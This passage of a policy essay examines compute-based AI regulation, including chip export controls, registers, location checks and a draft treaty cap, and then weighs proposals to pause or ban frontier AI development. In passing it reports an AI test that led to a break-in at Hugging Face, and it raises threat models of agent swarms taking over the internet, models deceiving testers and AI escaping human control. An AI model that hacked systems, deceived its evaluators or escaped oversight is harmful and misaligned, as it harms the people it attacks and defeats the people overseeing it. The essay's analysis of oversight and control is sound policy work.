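Officials can check how a company uses its computers more easily than they can check most of what it reports about its models. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that cost about $30,000 each, and only a few companies can make them. Model weights are much easier to steal and copy. Many proposals for stronger regulation therefore start with the chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

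Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so rules about them need not affect phones or laptops.

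Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably find one with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with the equivalent of 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country or company that loses access to new ones gradually falls behind.

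### Export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Trump administration loosened these controls. In August 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15% of the sales revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In January 2026, it began considering applications to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China.

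The United States has since tightened its export controls on chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to such a company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

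An H100 chip counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold and about a tenth of California's. The rule therefore keeps Chinese companies out of the largest foreign clusters but still lets them rent enough computing power to train a fairly capable model. It counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, but a company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones.

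Congress may soon tighten export controls further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, through agreement with allies if possible, or unilaterally if not. The Chip Security Act covers chip tracking. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one is not yet law.

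These controls restrict who may have the chips. They do not limit what an American company does with its own chips, and they would not have affected the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Registers, customer checks and location checks

Belfield proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and recording each transfer from the factory to its destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Random audits would test the records. This would also be a reporting requirement, but inspectors could verify the reports by counting chips, and there is no comparable way to verify a safety framework.

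The United States has no such register. The November rule creates a small part of one. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies if someone reports the details every month. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

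The same rule introduces customer checks by requiring suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre establishes who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House's Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce license remote access directly when it poses a serious risk (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). These checks screen for customers with ties to particular countries, so a reckless start-up with no such ties would pass. To catch it, cloud companies would also have to ask their largest customers what they were training.

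Location checks could show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of that computer. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, which would let them answer from anywhere.

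The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or another way to monitor exported chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors for government audits. Eastland does not suggest that the software can stop a chip from working. Belfield describes stronger mechanisms that slow or stop a chip unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

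### Permission to train a model

Neither American nor EU law requires a developer to get permission for a large training run. Belfield's scheme would phase in such a requirement. At first, companies would notify the government of any run above about 10^26 operations. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights and the plans for testing it. Eventually a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

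To catch secret runs, auditors would receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres were using their chips. They could also send computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors could run this test without seeing any of the customer's data. Governments could bar companies that broke the rules from accumulating more chips.

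Belfield would extend the system abroad through an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries in a "Secure Chips Agreement" would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. It might take a long time to gain real powers, as the nuclear agency adopted its model agreement on inspections in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

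In his 2024 scheme, Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only the few largest models. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic suggest that it should have fallen instead. Belfield did acknowledge that large efficiency gains, or better ways to train across scattered sites, would make his proposals "much less motivating".

### A cap agreed between states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted a treaty with much lower limits. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country.

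| Activity | Limit in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Register of those clusters | Within 120 days, then updated every 90 days |
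| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval |

The ban would begin at a hundredth of California's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that level in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train successors of the same size except for approved purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

For a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and agree in writing. The treaty's technical staff could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

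Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. A cluster that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

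Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

### How far the controls have held China back

China's position is the best available test of whether limits on chips work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, that is only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's researchers estimated Horinger's computing power partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment, which also supports the claim that large sites are hard to hide.

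China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-speed memory limits Huawei's production. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its chips that year would provide only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

But 7% of an enormous data centre is still a lot of computing power. At 40% of its rated speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. It could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in about nine hours, so the treaty needs inspectors already on site. American controls have probably reduced how many large models China can train at once, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve, but they have not made a large training run impossible.

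The effect on Chinese models is also smaller than the difference in hardware suggests. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the restrictions haven't slowed China's progress. The institute instead explains the short lag by distillation from stronger models. If so, Chinese developers rely partly on the computing power used to train those models, and the lag is weak evidence of how fast they would progress if the leaders were also under a limit.

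### Smuggling and scattered sites

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines go to cloud companies and data centres. Huang said the smuggling happens further along this chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken export law.

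The senators concentrated on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some attempts to inspect shipments failed. Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of falsely claiming to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, some of which had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whoever is right, Nvidia could not say with confidence where its chips were. Chips can be counted only if someone tracks them after the first sale, so the testimony supports creating a register as much as it counts against export controls.

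Developers could also evade a limit by spreading a training run over many small sites. This used to be very inefficient, because chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, enough to need approval under the draft treaty but far below the level it would ban. China has since opened a computing network across 40 cities. It achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. That claim about the network is weak evidence that anyone can train a frontier model on it.

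The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find them. Fifty groups of 16 H100s would cost about $25 million and, if separating them caused no loss of efficiency, could reach the banned 10^24 operations in about two weeks. Each group would be far smaller than the clusters Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to detect easily. Evasion is much harder at frontier scale, because matching Horinger would take about 5,000 such groups.

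### How fast a cap would have to fall

To hold capability constant, a cap would have to fall as fast as training efficiency rises. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain a year, while the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues is sixfold. The treaty's cap of 10^24 would have to fall like this:

| Time since the start | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
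| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

That is a cut of about 9% or 14% every month. After five years at the faster rate, a single H100 could perform the permitted number of operations in a day and a half, though it might not have enough memory for the model. By then, inspectors would have to monitor individual machines. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design most language models use, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

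The treaty's technical director could lower the cap immediately if delay were dangerous, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change. If the cap had to fall every month, each government could regularly block the reduction.

The usual reply is that efficiency gains depend on computing power. Researchers find better training methods by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan, whose figures show how much Anthropic has gained from better methods, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, efficiency would improve more slowly with fewer chips, so the cap could fall more slowly too.

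This is a good argument for limiting the total number of chips developers can use, but a weaker one for limiting individual training runs. A company barred from training one huge model can use the same chips to run thousands of small experiments and find ways to get more capability from less computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, and to verify the ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Without such a restriction, a cap on training would probably delay dangerous models by only a few years.

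### What limits would cost

The amount of surveillance depends heavily on where the limit is. Monitoring a dozen giant data centres would affect a few rich companies, and the puzzles that Belfield describes would reveal little about their customers. The treaty's limit of 16 chips would also cover universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Inspectors could see, but not take away, the medical records or trade secrets in a hospital's training data. A low enough limit would cover home computers too, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

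Limits would also give great power to whoever controls the chips. Under the treaty, two governments would decide what everyone else may train. Countries without chips might resent this, as many resent the division between nuclear powers and the rest. A government that could switch off chips remotely could do so in a trade dispute, or against a company it disliked. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent AI. That is a serious answer for anyone who expects such an AI soon, but it is much less persuasive to someone who doubts that one is coming, because the new powers over computing would exist either way.

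The lost benefits are harder to estimate. A strict cap would leave today's models in use but prevent whatever later models might have contributed to medicine, science or the economy. Companies can measure the cost of milder controls. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026, and ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

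Other states can also respond. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic chips. The more China relies on its own chips, the less influence the United States has over how China uses them. For now, a shortage of domestic chips limits this response. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until at least 2028.

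Governments can also use export controls as a bargaining chip. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted companies. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes the suspension as part of trade negotiations with China. A government that regards chip controls as protection against a catastrophe would have to keep them even when it wanted other concessions from China.

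The treaty carries the greatest risk of conflict. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or refused to join, but the treaty would also let them disrupt that country's AI development. A large data centre could break the treaty's cap in nine hours, so members might have to decide whether to intervene before they were sure what the chips were computing.

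## Pauses and bans

Scher and colleagues want to limit chips to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Other advocates call directly for a law or an agreement under which developers would stop or slow down until they could show that their next systems were safe.

### Why a report may come too late

The case for stopping AI development is that some catastrophes could not be undone. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped somebody kill a large part of humanity, a report would come too late. Nobody can yet show that a system much more capable than today's would not do either. An earlier warning would help only if officials stopped the work while the danger was still in dispute. Advocates therefore want work to stop by default until the developer can justify resuming it.

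Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes" (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). A draft bill from Sanders's office (2026) quotes a statement in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until most of the public is firmly behind the idea.

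The legislators behind the three state reporting laws now largely agree with supporters of pauses and bans. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, call coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They still want governments to act, but they expect the technology to move faster than governments do.

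Supporters of pauses and bans are probably right about how soon the danger could arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's planned law might not take effect until January 2028, after that period ends.

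The argument is weaker if smaller accidents come before a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face break-in is evidence for both sides. It gave a warning without hurting anyone, as defenders of reporting hope such accidents will. But OpenAI had seen earlier signs of the same behaviour and let its test continue.

### Why companies do not pause on their own

Several AI companies have said they would halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely. Sanders's office says that none has taken "meaningful steps to back up these words", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found in its AI Safety Index that several companies had weakened their promises. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases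 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slowed down alone would lose too much. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do, so promises are worthless without penalties. Company heads describe a slightly different situation, in which they would slow down if others did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. The next month Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

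If AI companies are sincere when they offer to stop as long as everyone else does, each would rather slow down together than race, and they mainly lack proof that the others have slowed down. Reliable verification could then achieve much of what would otherwise require fines. But a company that expects the others not to stop can make the same offer without giving anything up.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

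### What a pause has to specify

A rule that says only "stop" would be impossible to follow or enforce. It has to settle five things:

- What stops. Developers might have to stop training larger models, using AI to do AI research, or releasing new products. A ban on releases alone would let a company keep improving its internal models.
- What triggers it. The pause could begin on a fixed date, after an incident, or when a model reaches a stated capability.
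- Who verifies it. Inspectors can monitor chips, and evaluators inside a company can see what its researchers are doing.
- What ends it. A date is clear but has nothing to do with safety. A safety test is better in principle, but somebody has to design the test and decide who has passed.
- What happens to existing models. Companies could keep selling them, but further training or better software around them can add dangerous abilities.

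The best-known early proposal for a pause was an open letter published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who supported the letter, founded the AI company xAI that year.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

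Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined superintelligence in two ways. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference matters because someone could plausibly argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US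 government.

The "precursor" rule reaches further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and one about getting around restrictions to hack into computers. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, and the ban would cover use inside a company.

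Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning a court would dissolve them. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

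Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw today's AI. It cites the sponsors' press release, which says that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection seems correct, judging by the text Reason quotes. The word "possess" could also cover people who have downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits, and "fund" could cover their investors. The sponsors could reply that they want to pause development because today's models have these abilities. That position is coherent, but it is much more drastic than banning a system that doesn't exist yet, and this is not obvious from a bill with "superintelligence" in its title.

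Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer who did not foresee that a model would acquire a listed trait would not be committing a crime. But developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and almost anyone training a large one knows that it might acquire such a trait. Until the department had written its rules, researchers would not know which precautions were enough.

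Congress could narrow the bill by exempting existing models from the ban on possession and by defining each trait with a test. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar exemption for the use of existing models. In November, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. The full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

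A definition would have to distinguish a programmer's assistant from a system that runs a research programme by itself. Some measurement is possible. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A legislature could cap such a figure, or the share of computing that AI researchers use, as California's November report proposes.

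### The call for a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework

The statement by Bores and colleagues, dated 3 September and signed by five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, asks all frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing (MAP) framework immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties could verify it. Three of the signatories, Alex Bores, Daniel Didech and Scott Wiener, announced the statement the next day, KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

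The statement leaves the speed, the trigger and the penalties to the companies, but it says the slowdown should last until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. The principle is attractive, but nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. Researchers can report that a model completes longer tasks than last year's and deceives its testers less often, but they cannot use those results to show whether safety or capability has advanced more.

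A voluntary framework could start much sooner than a law, and companies know better than legislators which steps in training are the most dangerous. The weakness is that the companies under the most commercial pressure would write the rules. The legislators partly acknowledge this by insisting that their proposal does not replace government action.

### Amodei's slowdown and the replies to it

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world, deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

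His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In June the company had said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*.

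OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Mint, *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*), and Hassabis also expressed support. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, while Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried regulation could help China.

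President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said some guardrails were possible, but that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen". He later wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", citing his administration's treatment of Anthropic as an example (Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*). The June shutdown of Fable 5 supports his claim when it comes to stopping a model, but export law gives the government no obvious way to slow research inside an American company.

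Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve its lead. Karpf's main point is that the industry should not regulate itself, and this conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace. It is a weaker reason to reject a slowdown, because the danger is the same whoever profits from reducing it.

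Keeping the promises has also proved difficult. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. If so, verification is already limited at companies that volunteered for it, and a company that joined reluctantly would presumably share less.

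### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a different kind of agreement at the White House. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

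Each company promised four layers of control, set out in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

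Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves.

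The accord covers training, so it would have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its outside auditor goes beyond what California requires. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. But its four layers direct bad news to the company's own board, do not require anyone to tell a government or the public, and do not slow anything down. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

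| Proposal | What stops or slows | Start | Who checks | End | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development; superintelligence permanently | When enacted | New federal department | Pause ends once rules and reviews are in place | Apparently illegal if they have a precursor trait |
| MAP framework | For the companies to negotiate | Immediately | Third parties | When safety is demonstrably ahead | Not addressed |
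| Amodei's plan | The rate at which capabilities improve | Evaluators now, joint limits later | Evaluators inside companies | No fixed end | Stay in use |
| Joint Commitment | Nothing | Signed 29 September | Outside auditor and board committee | None | Companies monitor them |

### How much time a lead over China can buy

The most common objection to any slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American lead is about six and a half months, which can be used to calculate roughly how much time the United States could gain by slowing down unilaterally.

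Suppose that both countries normally progress at the same speed, that the lead is L months, and that American companies slow to a fraction s of their normal speed while Chinese companies carry on. China draws level after

L ÷ (1 − s) months.

If the United States slows down alone, the time it can gain for safety work before losing its lead is limited to the length of that lead, however much it slows. With a lead of 6.5 months, American companies working at half speed would stay ahead for 13 months. They would make 6.5 months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain 6.5 months for safety work. At 80% speed, the lead would last 32.5 months and the companies would make 26 months' worth of progress, so the gain would again be 6.5 months. A complete stop would also gain 6.5 months.

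Amodei wants a year or two, so his plan works only if China slows down too. He recognises this and proposes tighter controls on chips and on distillation. If Chinese progress depends partly on distilling American models, slower American progress would also slow China, even without those controls. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, at least in the ability to advance the frontier without someone to follow, and he does not consider China a strong objection to a pause.

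The other way to gain time is an agreement with China. China's first public reaction was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Tighter chip controls make that suspicion understandable, so the two ways of slowing China may work against each other. There has been some cooperation, however. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is a modest reporting measure, but two governments that wanted to negotiate a pause would need something like it.

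Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's stated reasons for rejecting one include AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Neither reason depends on what China does. If those reasons are enough on their own, progress in negotiations with China would not change his mind.

### Delayed cures

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares his optimism would expect a delay to lead to deaths too, although nobody will be able to identify the victims.

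The disagreement over a pause depends on how many deaths the delay would cause and how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a pause delayed this by one year, 6 million more people would die. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 830 million. In expectation, the pause would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.3%. For human extinction, a reduction of about 0.07 points would be enough.

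The 5% is the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate for rapid progress. Under the 1% estimate for slow progress, a pause would have to remove most of the risk to be justified. The calculation leaves out future generations, economic gains, and the medical work that existing models could continue to do during a pause. It also doesn't establish whether a year's delay would make AI safer, which is the most uncertain number. Amodei's argument that researchers now have something useful to study is therefore important, since a pause in which nobody learned anything would do the same harm without saving anyone.

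### When the pause ends

Progress can also build up during a pause. If companies stopped training large models for a year but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could use the new chips and better methods together when the pause ended. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a year of better methods alone would have the same effect as six times the computing power. The first models after the pause might then be a bigger jump than any that developers had handled before, and every company would want to be the first to build one.

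A slower pace avoids much of this, because companies would still take each step but with more time between them. A full pause would need a gradual restart, for instance with a limit on how much each new model could improve on the last. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act makes the restart depend on the new department's reviews, which is better than setting a fixed date. But companies would then have a strong reason to press for quick and lenient rules, and a president who wanted the pause to end could appoint officials who would write such rules.

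### Antitrust law

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow AI development. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, which for a frontier model could be a very large sum.

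Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Sharing safety research or agreeing on common tests is much less legally risky than agreeing on a speed limit, but the MAP framework involves a speed limit. A letter from five state legislators gives companies no immunity. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand reports, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants an antitrust defence. A president would have to declare that slowing AI serves national defence, and Trump has taken the opposite view. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not be making an agreement.

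### State power over research

A ban has to cover research as well as products, or companies would continue until they were one step from the forbidden system. The sponsors of the ban rely on a comparison with existing government restrictions on nuclear and biological weapons work, but those apply mostly to rare materials and a fairly small number of specialists. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. The same experiment can improve both a medical model and a hacking model, so officials enforcing the ban would have to monitor a great deal of harmless work.

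They would also acquire a power that is easy to abuse. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a cabinet department, whose head is chosen by the president, would help decide whose research was criminal. In the same September posts that attacked Amodei, Trump warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Published tests, quick access to a court and independent commissioners with fixed terms would reduce the danger. Supporters of a ban can fairly add that letting a few unelected executives decide how much risk everyone else must bear also concentrates power.

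### Resilience instead of a pause

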